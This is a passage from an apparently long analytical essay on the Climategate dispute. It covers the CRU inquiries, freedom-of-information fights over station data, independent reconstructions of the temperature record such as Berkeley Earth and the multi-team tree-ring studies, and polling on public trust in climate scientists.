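Three British inquiries reported in 2010. The Commons committee held a single hearing. The university commissioned the other two. Lord Oxburgh's panel assessed CRU's published science, and Sir Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, led a review of the unit's conduct. Russell and his colleagues had no doubts about the scientists' rigour and honesty, and found nothing to undermine the IPCC's conclusions. But they found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness".

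The most quoted e-mail, from 1999, mentions a "trick" to "hide the decline". Some tree-ring series match thermometer readings until about 1960 but don't show the warming after that. Jones dropped the later part of one such series from a graph for the World Meteorological Organization and continued the line with thermometer readings. The Commons committee accepted that "trick" meant a neat method, and pointed out that CRU had discussed the mismatch in several papers.

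Russell and colleagues were stricter. They thought cutting and joining data could be legitimate, but that this graph was misleading because it didn't make clear what he had done. Their view is better because a discussion in a journal doesn't help someone who sees only the graph. The mismatch matters because tree rings that didn't show recent warming could also have failed to show medieval warming.

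Russell and colleagues were more lenient about deleted e-mails. In May 2008 Jones asked Mann to delete messages about the IPCC's 2007 report and to pass the request on. They called this clear incitement, but said they had seen no attempt to delete anything already requested. That is hard to reconcile with evidence in the Commons report that Jones forwarded a formal request for e-mails about the IPCC report on 9 May and asked for the deletions on 29 May. No court considered the matter. Deliberately destroying requested information is an offence, but a prosecution had to begin within six months, and the e-mails came out 18 months later.

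Critics did not accept the inquiries as independent. In *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for a British group that campaigns against climate policy, Montford complained that the inquiries were hurried, that their panels lacked balance, and that CRU had a say in which papers Oxburgh's panel examined. Russell's team interviewed CRU and university staff but none of the critics, on the grounds that it was making no findings about them. These complaints have some merit, because the university commissioned both reviews and had its own reputation to protect.

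### Could an outsider rebuild the temperature record?

Some critics alleged that CRU had withheld the primary data and made improper adjustments, so Russell's team tried to build a global land temperature record without any help from CRU. This part of the team's work doesn't rely on readers' trust in it.

The team downloaded station records from two public archives in the United States, the Global Historical Climatology Network and the National Center for Atmospheric Research. As a further test, it got data directly from Japan's weather service. It kept every station with enough data to calculate a normal, meaning the station's own average over a base period, and made no other selection or adjustment. Using each station's departures from its normal allows a mountain station and a coastal one to be averaged together. The team then averaged these departures in boxes of five degrees of latitude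 by five of longitude, combined the boxes into a global figure, and smoothed the result over five years.

It did this three times, using one archive's data before and after the archive adjusted it, and the other archive's unadjusted data. All three curves agreed closely with CRU's. The code was a few hundred lines long and took less than two days to write.

This small independent rebuilding answered the most serious allegation. If CRU had distorted the trend through its choice of stations or its adjustments, the curve from unadjusted public data should have looked different from CRU's. The test can't reveal errors in the underlying measurements, though, because the archives and CRU drew on many of the same stations. Russell and colleagues said they were not judging whether any of the curves was correct.

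To rerun CRU's own analysis, an outsider needed to know exactly which stations it used, and about 1,000 of the 4,138 in the current version were not on any published list until 2007. Even with the list, Russell's team could match only 90% of stations to the larger public archive, because names and identification numbers differed between collections. CRU's critics were therefore right that nobody outside could rerun its calculation, although anyone could check the warming trend, as its defenders said.

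The test also covered only thermometer data. Tree-ring data often had no second archive. CRU had used a disputed set from the Yamal peninsula in Siberia, and the raw measurements were not easy to get until 2009. Only one person had asked CRU for them, and CRU, which did not own them, had correctly referred that person to the owners. Russell and colleagues still thought CRU should have made sure the data behind its publications reached an archive sooner.

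### Why the university lost

On 24 July 2009, the day the wave of requests began, Jonathan Jones, an Oxford professor (not the Jones who ran CRU), asked for a file of station data that CRU had sent to Georgia Tech, an American university. East Anglia refused, and he complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the information laws. The ICO's *Decision Notice* (2011) sets out each of East Anglia's reasons for refusing and why the ICO rejected it.

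| Reason for refusing | University's argument | Commissioner's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Already public | A public archive had the same data for 85.5% of the stations | The university had not said which stations, and its method for matching them took four computer programs |
| International relations | Foreign weather services might stop sharing data | This was possible, but the university had to show that it was more likely than not |
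| Intellectual property | The university and the weather services would lose control of data they had invested in | There was no convincing evidence of actual harm |
| Suppliers' interests | Weather services could lose income from their data | There was very little evidence of why any service objected |

The university's most substantial reason was its agreements with data owners. Many national weather services restrict what others may do with their data, and some sell it. One licence the university produced, from Britain's Met Office, barred users from passing data to third parties under any circumstances. But some of CRU's agreements were verbal, unrecorded and at least ten years old, and CRU had already passed this file to another university.

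In December 2009 the Met Office wrote to weather services around the world asking permission to publish their data. Services responsible for about 35% of the stations in the disputed file agreed to release all or most of it, often with minor conditions. Those responsible for 61% did not reply or gave no final decision. Only Trinidad and Tobago refused, and it accounted for two of the roughly 1,750 stations.

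The outcome therefore depended almost entirely on how to treat services that had not replied. CRU's practice had been to count no reply as a refusal, unless the data were already in the public archive. The Commissioner would not assume that these services would object, let alone retaliate, and ordered disclosure in June 2011. The university did not appeal, and Palmer (2011), its information policy manager, sent Jones the files on 27 July.

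The rest of CRU's station data came out the same month. The Met Office's *Land surface climate station records* includes every station in the CRU dataset except 19 in Poland, whose weather service had refused. It also includes open-source programs for turning the records into a global average. On RealClimate, Gavin (2011), in *CRUTEM3 data release (except Poland)*, pointed out that the missing stations made little difference to the average for the hemisphere. He also explained that every other service had either agreed or not responded, so a lack of response was now treated as consent.

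### Harassment, or checking?

The scientists who resisted these requests had better reasons than the e-mails suggest. Answering them took up a small group's time. Some data came with conditions set by their owners, and a scientist who broke those conditions might lose access to the data. Most of the station data had been public for years, yet the people demanding CRU's copy had not used the public data to produce a rival temperature record. Some requesters were plainly hostile, and a reply tended to bring another request.

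Ben Santer, a climate scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, gave the most detailed account of being asked for data in *Close Encounters of the Absurd Kind* (2010). In 2008 he and his colleagues published a comparison of climate models with satellite measurements. It contradicted an earlier paper by David Douglass and others. By his account, McIntyre asked for the model data ten days later. Santer replied that the raw data were in an open archive that more than 3,400 scientists were using. McIntyre then filed two freedom-of-information requests for Santer's intermediate calculations, and in one he also asked for two years of e-mails.

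The intermediate calculations converted model temperatures at particular heights into averages over thick layers of the atmosphere, which is what satellites measure. McIntyre could have done them himself, because the method was published and Douglass's team had applied it to the same raw data and got similar numbers. McIntyre complained on his blog, Santer began to receive threatening e-mails, and other people complained to Santer's superiors and to the Department of Energy. A little over a month after the requests, Santer released the calculations so that he could get back to work. He added that McIntyre had never audited the Douglass paper, which Santer thought contained serious statistical errors.

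Santer shows that auditors did not need the requested material to reproduce his result, and that the requests harmed him. He is less convincing when he calls them frivolous, because intermediate numbers help an auditor who gets a different answer find the step where the two calculations diverge. Those numbers already existed, and posting them with the paper would have taken little effort. The request for two years of e-mails is much harder to defend, because an auditor does not need correspondence to check a calculation.

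Others have warned that the problem is general. Russell and colleagues thought campaigns of requests could overwhelm small research groups, and asked the ICO for guidance on how to respond. In 2016 the psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Dorothy Bishop argued in *Nature* that opponents of research can use demands for data and complaints to employers to harass researchers.

Researchers have to share data with their worst critics too. Someone who wants to find a mistake will look harder than a colleague who expects to find none. McIntyre and McKitrick, for example, found the centring error that the journal's reviewers had missed. If authors may refuse people whose motives they distrust, they can choose their own auditors, and will tend to choose gentle ones. Refusal also looks like concealment. The Commons committee thought CRU's results would have been credible even without public data,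 because other groups had reached the same conclusions, but that refusing to share had encouraged claims of a conspiracy.

RealClimate's *The Muir Russell report* (2010) complained of the "obvious bad faith" of many requesters but accepted that their motives had no bearing on what the law required scientists to release. Limiting what people can demand is a better way to handle abuse than judging who they are.

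### What became normal practice

In 2010, climate scientists did not normally publish all the data and code behind their papers. A member of the Commons committee asked Phil Jones whether all his papers had come with the data and programs needed to test them. Jones said they had not, because that was not standard practice in the field, and added that maybe it should be. Russell and colleagues found that funders rarely had detailed requirements for releasing data or code.

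Rules on sharing data and code then tightened. From January 2011, the National Science Foundation required applicants to include a plan for managing and sharing their data. *Nature* began asking authors in 2014 to state whether their code was available, and in 2016 to do the same for data. According to Carbon Brief's *Time to move on*, the University of East Anglia hired staff to put more than 20 years of CRU data in one place.

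The clearest change in research on past climates came from PAGES 2k, an international project that collects proxy records covering the last 2,000 years. Its 2017 database contains 692 records from 648 places. The project published its criteria for including a record, such as its length, how well its dates are known and evidence that it responds to temperature. It released the data in a common machine-readable format, with information on where each record came from. For a related special issue of *Climate of the Past*, authors had to put the data behind their papers in a public archive. In 2003 McIntyre had to ask Mann for a file, but a critic can now download the collection, remove any tree-ring records that seem unsuitable and rerun the analysis.

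There is good evidence that the dispute caused particular releases. Mann released his code a month after Barton's letters, and Santer published his calculations because of the requests. CRU's station list came out after a requester appealed. The university was already working with the Met Office on permissions in August 2009, before the e-mails were published but several years after people started asking for the data. It seems unlikely that all this would have happened when it did without outside pressure.

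The evidence that the dispute changed the general rules is much weaker. The World Meteorological Organization had agreed in 1995 that members should exchange a large class of weather data without restriction. A 1998 US law extended freedom of information to data from federally funded research. Public archives of tree-ring and ice-core data predated the dispute. The later rules at *Nature* and the National Science Foundation applied to all of science, where failed replications in psychology and medicine were a bigger worry than tree-ring studies.

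Geoffrey Boulton, a member of Russell's team, went on to chair the Royal Society's 2012 study of open data, so at least one person links the dispute to later work on openness. *Learning the lessons of Climategate* (Raman and Pearce, 2020) notes that demands for openness came from people sympathetic to the climate cause as well as from sceptics. The dispute probably sped up a move toward openness that climate science was already making.

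### Rules that work for both sides

Scientists' fear of harassment and critics' need for data are less at odds than the dispute suggests, and some of the rules that came out of it helped both groups. The most useful rule is to publish data, code and a list of sources alongside the paper, as both the Commons committee and Russell's team recommended. Critics then don't need to ask for the material, and authors don't have to decide whether they deserve an answer. Preparing one archive also takes less work than answering 60 letters.

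Disclosure rules can also separate evidence from correspondence. After American scientists protested that the 1998 law could expose all their working papers, the government defined research data as the factual records needed to validate findings. It excluded drafts, preliminary analyses, plans, peer reviews and messages to colleagues. Under that definition, CRU would have released its station list at once, and McIntyre would not have received Santer's e-mails. Russell and colleagues wanted Britain to consider a similar distinction.

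British law already allowed some refusals that did not depend on who was asking. The Environmental Information Regulations have exceptions for unfinished work and for requests that are "manifestly unreasonable". The Commissioner who ordered the release of the station data also upheld several of the university's refusals. In June 2012, in *University of East Anglia (Decision Notice)* (2012), he rejected a complaint about a series of requests concerning CRU and the Russell review, some of which the university had refused as manifestly unreasonable. In March 2012, in *University of East Anglia (Decision Notice)* (2012), he let the university withhold certain e-mails to protect international relations and personal data. International relations had failed as a reason for withholding temperatures, so the university could not just cite the exception but had to show that releasing the particular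 document would do harm.

When scientists used data that somebody else owned and wouldn't release, the Commons committee asked them to say so openly and explain why they could not share it. The Met Office did roughly this in 2011. It named the countries that had agreed to release data, listed their conditions, and stated that 19 Polish stations were missing. Anyone could then run the programs without those stations and compare the result with the published global average.

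## What did independent rebuilding settle that criticism had not?

Critics could use open station data to recompute an average, but that did not show whether the thermometers were well placed or whether a different method would give a different trend. Between 2007 and 2013, outsiders tested both and found about the same warming over land as before. Rebuilding did less to settle what caused that warming, or how warm the Middle Ages were, which was the question in the hockey stick dispute.

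### Thermometers next to buildings

Anthony Watts, who runs the sceptical blog Watts Up With That, suspected that heat from buildings and car parks had inflated the warming trend in the United States. From June 2007 to February 2010, more than 650 volunteers photographed the surroundings of thermometers in the US Historical Climatology Network, the country's standard source for long-term temperature trends. Watts's project graded the sites on a five-class scale that the government had adopted for a newer network. A class 1 thermometer stands on open, level ground at least 100 metres from artificial heat. A class 5 thermometer is right next to or above a heat source, such as on a roof.

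*Analysis of the impacts of station exposure* (Fall, Watts and colleagues, 2011) used grades for 1,007 stations, or 82.5% of the network, and only 80 of them were in the two best classes. The volunteers had shown that many stations were badly sited, but a bad site doesn't necessarily produce a false trend. If a wall makes a thermometer read 1 °C too high in both 1980 and 2008, the measured warming between those years is still right. The trend is wrong only if the site or the instrument changes during that time.

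Menne, Williams and Palecki (2010), in *On the reliability of the U.S. surface temperature record*, made the first test using the volunteers' grades. They worked for the government centre that maintains the record, so this was not an outside audit. Grades were available for just over 40% of the network, which gave them 71 good sites and 454 poor ones. They calculated the trend since 1980 for each group, in °C per decade:

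| Readings | Good sites | Poor sites |
|---|---|---|
| Daily highs, unadjusted | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Daily lows, unadjusted | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Daily highs, adjusted | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Daily lows, adjusted | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Before any adjustment, the poor sites had warmed more slowly than the good ones, the opposite of what Watts expected. Menne and colleagues traced this to a change of equipment. From the mid-1980s, many stations replaced glass thermometers in wooden shelters with electronic sensors, which ended up closer to buildings because the cables to their indoor displays were short. But the new sensors also gave lower daily highs and slightly higher lows. About 75% of the poor sites had them, compared with 30% of the good ones. Most of the difference disappeared after adjustments for the time of day when observers took readings and for sudden jumps that neighbouring stations didn't share.

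The volunteers fairly objected that this test used unfinished grades. Fall and colleagues report that about a third of the stations first classed as good turned out to be poor, and that the early visits had favoured stations near cities. They repeated the comparison for 1979 to 2008 with the completed survey. To see whether chance could explain a difference between classes, they shuffled the grades among stations 10,000 times and recalculated the trends. They also compared the best and worst stations with middling stations nearby, in case the differences came from geography.

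Watts and his co-authors found that poor siting exaggerated the warming of daily low temperatures and hid some of the warming of daily highs, by similar amounts. In the adjusted data, the average temperature rose by about 0.32 °C per decade whichever class of station they used. When they corrected only for the time of observation, the trend from the best sites was within 0.01 °C per decade of the whole network's. The results did not support Watts's main suspicion, that poor siting had inflated the average warming trend.

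Siting did matter for a different quantity, the gap between daytime highs and night-time lows. Over a century, this gap shrinks by about 0.4 °C at the worst sites and shows no trend at the best. The result for average temperature also depends more on the adjustments over the long run. Without the full adjustments, the data show the worst stations warming about twice as fast as the best from 1895 to 2009, so someone who distrusts the adjustments can still argue that poor siting affects the average trend.

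The 2011 paper's result did not end the argument, even for Watts, who co-wrote the paper. In July 2012 he released a draft paper, with McIntyre as a co-author, that reassessed the sites. *Blog review of Watts et al 2012* (Variable Variability, 2012) quotes the draft's trends for 1979 to 2008 as 0.155 °C per decade at good sites and 0.248 °C at poor ones. The draft concluded that the reported US trend was "spuriously doubled", but *Watts' New Paper*, published on Skeptical Science, a site that rebuts climate sceptics, argued that the draft's own analysis did not support this. Watts, Jones and colleagues were still pursuing the question in 2015, using 410 selected stations, in the conference abstract *Comparison of Temperature Trends Using an Unperturbed Subset* (2015). The draft and the abstract are weaker evidence than the 2011 paper.

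### Berkeley Earth

The lower 48 states cover less than 2% of the Earth's surface, so the survey could not settle much about global warming. Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to re-examine the whole land temperature record. He had written favourably about McIntyre and McKitrick's work in 2004, and by his own account, problems in earlier studies had made him doubt that global warming existed. In early 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to test the sceptics' main objections.

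A copy of the donor list in bhotimes' *Financial Support* (2012) shows that the largest gift in the project's first phase was $150,000 from the foundation of Charles Koch, an industrialist with large oil interests. A fund created by Bill Gates gave $100,000. The Charles Koch Foundation's *Foundation Statement on Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature Project* (2017) promises that grant recipients control their own findings. A funder's promise is weak evidence by itself, but the project's results make this one easier to believe.

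Earlier groups had used at most about 8,000 stations, chosen mainly for their long records. Berkeley Earth used 36,866, and could include short and broken records because of how it handled breaks. If a station moved uphill and its readings dropped by 2 °C, other groups would estimate the effect of the move and correct for it. Berkeley Earth cut the record in two at the break and treated the pieces as separate stations. Mosher and Hausfather, who took part in the project, report in *A new release from Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature* (2012) that a computer program made all the cuts and left 179,928 fragments.

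Physics Today's *Earth's land surface temperature trends* (2013) explains how the team put the fragments back together. It wrote each reading as a sum of four parts:

reading = average land temperature + effect of location + station offset + local weather

The location term accounts for latitude and altitude, and the offset accounts for anything peculiar to one fragment, such as a thermometer that reads high. Local weather should average to zero over long periods or large areas. The program therefore looked for the land averages and offsets that made the weather term as small as possible (in mean square), weighting stations by how closely their records tracked each other and how many other stations were nearby. It repeated the calculation, using the new offsets each time. In the uphill example, the two fragments get different offsets, so the 2 °C drop doesn't appear as cooling.

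In *A New Estimate of the Average Earth Surface Land Temperature*, Rohde, Muller and colleagues (2012) calculated that land warmed by 0.90 ± 0.05 °C from the 1950s to the 2000s. After 1880, their curve was similar to those of the established groups, including CRU. Mosher and Hausfather report that Rohde and Muller's team got the same result using only stations that CRU and NASA had left out, so neither group's choice of stations could have created the warming.

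### Who changed their minds?

In 2011 Muller accepted that the warming was real and that earlier estimates of its rate were right. *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (Muller, 2012) lists the evidence that persuaded him. His team had tested for bias from urban heat, station selection, poor stations and human adjustments, and none of them changed the conclusion much. These were specific objections, and he had found a test that could show each one to be wrong.

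He also wrote, on thinner evidence, that humans were "almost entirely the cause". His team had compared the temperature curve with several possible causes. Carbon dioxide matched it best, short dips followed volcanic eruptions, and the team found no sign of the sunspot cycle. Muller admitted that the match with carbon dioxide did not prove causation. Judith Curry, a climate scientist and co-author of some of the project's papers, thought the analysis far too simple. She was right to want more than a matching curve, because many things besides carbon dioxide have risen since 1750. The main case for a human cause rests on other evidence, including the physics of greenhouse gases.

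Curry (2011) did not dispute the temperatures themselves. In *Berkeley Surface Temperatures*, she wrote that the study was conducted very well and contained no particularly surprising results, though she had not handled the data herself. The science writer David Whitehouse, who was further removed from the project, took a similar view in *Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature*. He praised the team for posting its work and code but thought Muller's conclusions went too far.

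McIntyre had less to concede than people assumed. In Climate Audit's *First Thoughts on BEST* (2011), he welcomed the project, disclosed that Muller was a friend, and said he had never disputed that the world was warmer than in the nineteenth century. But he disputed one of the project's papers, *Earth Atmospheric Land Surface Temperature and Station Quality in the United States*, which found slightly less warming at bad American stations than at good ones. McIntyre could not match its station counts, and his own rough averages since 1979 showed warming of 0.27 °C per decade at bad stations and 0.22 °C at good ones. He noted that this comparison needed care because good and bad stations were unevenly spread across the country.

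Watts encouraged the project at first. According to Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST U-turn as study indicates warming*, he visited the team, helped it select stations and said he would accept its result "even if it proves my premise wrong". When the papers came out in October 2011, he objected that the team had sought publicity before peer review and called the work a "rush to judgement", according to This Is Not Cool's *Spinning and Armwaving Deniers Decide How Best to Deny BEST* (2011). *Best Science Not Press Release*, from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, made the same complaint about publicity. This was a reasonable criticism of the launch, but it did not show that the temperatures were wrong, and Watts announced his own draft with a press release nine months later.

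Some critics rejected the result outright. The main satellite records showed warming since 1979, but an article from the Independent Institute, another American think tank, argued that the land data must be faulty because satellites and weather balloons showed no warming of the atmosphere. The article was right, though, that Berkeley Earth had not confirmed the hockey stick. Thermometer records can't be used to test a claim about the year 1100, and Muller still thought the medieval period might have been as warm as today.

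Mainstream climate scientists already knew this, and RealClimate (2011) compared the result to the headline "Man Finds Sun Rises At Dawn". The temperatures added little to what was known, but having a doubter design the tests was valuable. Muller's team checked the objections that sceptics cared about, and it made the data and code available to anyone who still disagreed.

### Two thousand years, seven methods

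Rebuilding the medieval part of the record required proxies. In 2019 the PAGES 2k project ran seven statistical methods on records from its open database and published the resulting global reconstructions for the last 2,000 years in *Nature Geoscience*. The seven curves rose and fell together from decade to decade, and the fastest warming over periods of 20 years or longer came in the second half of the twentieth century. In a companion paper in *Nature*, Raphael Neukom and colleagues found that the warmest period of the last two millennia was in the twentieth century for more than 98% of the globe.

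Seven different methods produced the same result, so a quirk in one calculation can't explain it. This goes well beyond showing that the centring error had little effect on the 1998 curve. But all seven methods used the same collection of proxies, so their agreement supports the statistics much more strongly than it supports the tree-ring data.

### Fifteen teams, one set of trees

*The influence of decision-making in tree ring-based climate reconstructions* (Büntgen, Allen and colleagues, 2021) tested how much analysts' choices matter when everyone has the same tree-ring data. Fifteen experienced groups received the same nine sets of tree-ring widths. Working independently, each tried to produce the most reliable reconstruction it could of Northern Hemisphere summer temperatures over 2,000 years. Malcolm Hughes, one of the three scientists who produced the hockey stick, and Peter Huybers,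 who had checked the centring error, both co-wrote the paper.

The groups made different decisions at almost every step. Nine of them used all nine sites, five used seven and one used five. Two left out the western United States, where the disputed bristlecones grow. No two groups calibrated against the same thermometer data. A tree's rings tend to get narrower as it grows older, and the groups used different methods to remove this effect. A method that removes too much also removes slow changes in climate.

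All 15 curves showed cooling after large volcanic eruptions, and their average followed the thermometer record fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. But for the summer of 536, which followed a huge eruption, estimates from the same trees ranged from 0.38 °C to 3.36 °C below the 1961–1990 average. This is close to the worst case, since the groups disagreed most around the middle of the sixth century. Even for 2012, a year with plenty of thermometers, the estimates ranged from 0.22 °C to 1.67 °C above the average.

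Nine of the 15 reconstructions put their warmest summer between 1994 and 2016. A claim about the single warmest year, like the one the IPCC made about 1998, can therefore depend on who did the analysis. The groups' choices also affected how well their curves matched recent warming. Three groups tracked it closely after 1990, though one of them had mixed thermometer readings into its curve. Three others came out about 0.4 °C too cold for the 1990s. At least some of the well-known mismatch between tree rings and thermometers may come from the analysis.

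A single team's error bars don't include this spread because the team calculates them after making its choices, from the errors in the calibration years. If one team keeps the slow changes in the tree rings and another removes them, both can fit those years equally well and still disagree badly about the sixth century. Büntgen and colleagues therefore warn against choosing a method by its calibration scores alone.

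Suppose each team reports an error band of ±0.3 °C, or two standard errors of 0.15 °C, and the teams' central estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. If there is no particular reason to prefer one team, the two sources of error combine as

√(0.15² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.43 °C

and a band of two standard errors becomes about ±0.85 °C. Each team's own band was almost three times too narrow.

Büntgen and colleagues propose using the average of all 15 curves as the best estimate and their full range as the uncertainty due to method. That is better than trusting one team, but the range could be too wide because it includes some choices they consider poor, or too narrow because it leaves out any error in the nine sets of trees. The tree-ring data are public, but there is no archive of the 15 groups' code, so an outsider can't easily find out which decision affected which curve.

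The curves also agree strongly in recent times partly because the groups match them to modern thermometer readings. When Büntgen and colleagues aligned the curves on the years 536 to 565 instead, the disagreement shrank in the sixth century and grew in the twentieth.

### When does agreement count as evidence?

Two estimates are independent to the extent that their errors have different causes. Suppose n teams have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two teams' errors is ρ. Averaging their results then reduces the error only as much as averaging

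n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

fully independent estimates would. With 15 teams and ρ = 0, that is 15. With ρ = 0.5, it is 15/8, or fewer than two. Adding a thousand more teams would never get it above two.

The trouble is that nobody can read ρ off the results. If a fault in the data pushes every team's estimate up by 0.5 °C, the teams will agree just as well as they would have without it. Someone has to look at what they had in common:

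| Estimates compared | What differed | What they shared |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Earth and CRU, land only | Averaging method, treatment of breaks, many stations | Many station records |
| Berkeley Earth and the Met Office, land and ocean | Methods, many land stations | Ocean measurements |
| Seven PAGES 2k methods | Statistics | Proxy collection |
| Fifteen tree-ring teams | Site selection, age correction, calibration | Nine sets of trees |

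Berkeley Earth provides a good, though imperfect, independent check on the land record. Its data came from 14 existing databases, and Cato complained that it had reused the same temperature histories as everyone else. But Berkeley Earth also ran its analysis on stations that CRU and NASA had not used, which answers much of that complaint. That run can't rule out an error common to thermometers everywhere, but such an error would have to grow over the decades to produce a warming trend.

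The project's later global record is much less independent. *The Berkeley Earth Land/Ocean Temperature Record* (Rohde and Hausfather, 2020) combines the project's land temperatures with HadSST3, the Met Office's collection of sea-surface measurements, for the roughly 70% of the planet covered by oceans. Because the ocean data come from the Met Office, agreement with the Met Office's own record over the sea can help test how the two groups fill gaps in the data, but it is very weak evidence that the measurements are right.

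The best check on reconstructions of the distant past is to compare them with a different kind of evidence. Büntgen and colleagues compared their average curve with a reconstruction from wood density, which is less affected by the previous year's growth than ring width is. The correlation was 0.63 back to 1600 but 0.44 back to 600, partly because the density record includes only three sites before 1363. The average curve's correlation with the PAGES 2k series, which combines many kinds of proxy, was 0.73 for the second millennium and 0.60 for the full 2,000 years.

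The tree rings also showed less cooling between the mid-thirteenth century and about 1900 than the PAGES 2k series did. The comparison did not establish whether the methods or the proxies were responsible for the difference. The slope of the hockey stick's shaft is therefore still uncertain, despite far more data and many more teams than in 1998.

Evidence that is almost entirely independent of the station records also shows warming since the nineteenth century. McIntyre cited the retreat of glaciers when explaining why he had never disputed that warming. Thermometer placement doesn't affect glacier retreat, but the retreat gives only a rough estimate of how much the air has warmed.

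## Did scrutiny raise or lower public trust in climate science?

The e-mails of November 2009 lowered trust in climate scientists mainly among Americans who were already inclined to doubt them. Most other people hardly noticed the e-mails. Two research groups tracked average trust and got different results, but neither found a collapse, or much of a rise after the inquiries and data releases that followed. Nearly all the good measurements come from the United States, so these findings may not hold elsewhere.

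### Two sets of polls

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compared two national surveys of American adults. The first surveyed 2,164 people in October and November 2008, and the second surveyed 1,001 around New Year 2010, about a month after the e-mails reached the mainstream news. Both asked how much people trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming, on a four-point scale from "strongly distrust" to "strongly trust". The share who trusted them fell by 9 points to 74%, which was still far higher than the share who trusted television weather reporters (56%) or the mainstream media (36%).

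In the second survey, only 29% of respondents had heard of the e-mails, and about a quarter had followed the story at all. Of those who had followed it, 53% said it had reduced their trust in climate scientists, 43% said it had made no difference, and 5% said it had increased their trust. Those reporting less trust made up about 13% of all adults. Among people who had followed the story, 80% of conservatives and 9% of liberals reported less trust.

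Jon Krosnick, who studies public opinion at Stanford University, got a different result when he asked how much people trusted what scientists say about the environment, from "completely" to "not at all". Trust had not fallen since 2008, according to the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment's *Selected results from survey on public perceptions of climate change* (2010). In Stanford University's *Global Warming Poll* (2010), a telephone survey of 1,000 adults that June, 32% remembered news about the e-mails. Nine per cent of the whole sample thought the e-mails showed that climate scientists should not be trusted, and another 9% thought the opposite.

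| Measure | 2008 | Late 2009 | 2010 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiserowitz: trust scientists on global warming | 83% | no survey | 74% (January) | 76% (May 2011) |
| Leiserowitz: warming is happening | 71% | no survey | 57% (January) | 64% (May 2011) |
| Stanford: at least moderate trust in scientists on the environment | 68% | 70% | 71% (June) | 74% (2020) |
| Stanford: warming has probably been happening | 80% | 75% | 74% (June) | |

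*Trust in Scientists*, by Stanford University's Political Psychology Research Group, reports the 2020 figure, and Shwartz's *Majority of Americans continue to believe that global warming is real* reports the 75%.

### Why the polls disagree

Sampling error explains a little of the disagreement between the surveys. Stanford's 2010 poll had a margin of error of 4.4 points. If the 2009 poll had the same margin, the difference between them has a margin of 4.4 × √2, or about 6 points. A one-point rise is therefore compatible with a real fall of about 5 points, but not with a fall of 9. The drop that Leiserowitz and colleagues found is much too large to be chance.

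The wording probably matters more. In June 2010, 40% of Stanford's respondents chose "a moderate amount", which Stanford counts as trust. Someone who moved from "a lot" to "a moderate amount" after reading about the e-mails would not have changed Stanford's figure for trust. Leiserowitz and colleagues offered no middle answer, so people who were wavering had to choose between trust and distrust. Their question was also about global warming, while Stanford's was about the environment generally, and a person can trust scientists on polluted rivers but not on climate.

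Timing could matter too. Leiserowitz and colleagues mention two other polls, taken two weeks apart in late 2009 with identical questions. Trust in what scientists say about the environment dropped by 11% between them. The New Republic's *Can Climate Polls Tell Us Anything Useful*, apparently describing the later poll, put the share with little or no trust at about 40%. In Stanford's poll the following June, it was 29%. Trust may have dipped sharply and recovered within six months, or the two polling organisations may have reached different kinds of people. A quick recovery doesn't fit Leiserowitz and colleagues' own series very well, because trust had regained only 2 points there by May 2011.

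Some poll questions were close to useless for measuring trust. In Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2009), 59% of 1,000 adults polled in early December thought it at least somewhat likely that some scientists had falsified data to support their own beliefs about global warming. The question supplies a motive and asks only about "some" scientists, so even a person who trusts the field could reasonably answer yes. The published result also has no earlier figure for comparison, so it can't show that the e-mails changed anyone's mind.

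### The e-mails, the recession, the weather and the parties

Leiserowitz and colleagues' two surveys were more than a year apart, and the e-mails were public for only the last few weeks of that period. ABC News/Washington Post's *Conservatives, Republicans Move Away From Belief that the Earth is Warming* (2009) reports that belief in warming had already fallen from 85% in 2006 to 72% in November 2009, with the recent decline almost entirely among conservatives and Republicans. The interviews took place before the e-mails came out. In a follow-up poll a month later, 56% said they did not trust what scientists say about the environment, up from 49% in mid-2008. In *Fewer, Still Most, Back Regulations on Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, ABC News doubted that the e-mails were the cause, because similar shifts had preceded their release.

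Leiserowitz and colleagues conclude from people's self-reports that the e-mails had a significant effect, but these reports are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who already distrusted climate scientists in 2008 could truthfully say that the e-mails lowered their trust without contributing to the 9-point fall, because they were in the distrusting group both times. By early 2010 that group was 26% of adults, large enough to include all of the 13% who blamed the e-mails. The e-mails might therefore account for most of the fall or very little of it. Finding out would have required a survey of the same people before and after.

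The recession is a rival explanation. Unemployment rose from 6.6% in October 2008 to 10%, and people worried about their jobs may worry less about the climate. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010 and compared it with possible causes. The economy and signals from politicians had the largest effects. According to The Journalist's Resource, statements by Democrats in Congress raised concern, while Republican votes lowered it.

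But a national index can't easily separate the effects of two things that happen at once. A later study followed 1,043 individuals from 2008 to 2011. According to NCEL's *Policy Update*, a newsletter for environmentally minded state legislators, people in places with worse economic declines were no more likely to change their views on climate, but people's views did change with the environmental voting record of their own member of Congress. This study is better evidence than the index because it compares people with their own earlier answers, and it counts against the recession as the main cause.

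Weather is a weaker explanation for the decline. Brulle and colleagues found that extreme weather had no effect on national opinion. Polls had already shown the decline the previous spring, before the unusually cold and snowy December that preceded the winter survey, and November 2009 was the third-warmest November on record in the United States. Krosnick did find a limited link, attributing the small fall in belief in his polls to people who already distrusted climate scientists and thought recent weather had been cooler.

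That leaves party cues as the best-supported explanation for the fall in belief. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the e-mails, though, because politicians cited the e-mails. Senator James Inhofe, a Republican, called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists. Someone who had never read the e-mails could have heard from a trusted politician that the e-mails proved fraud.

### How long it lasted

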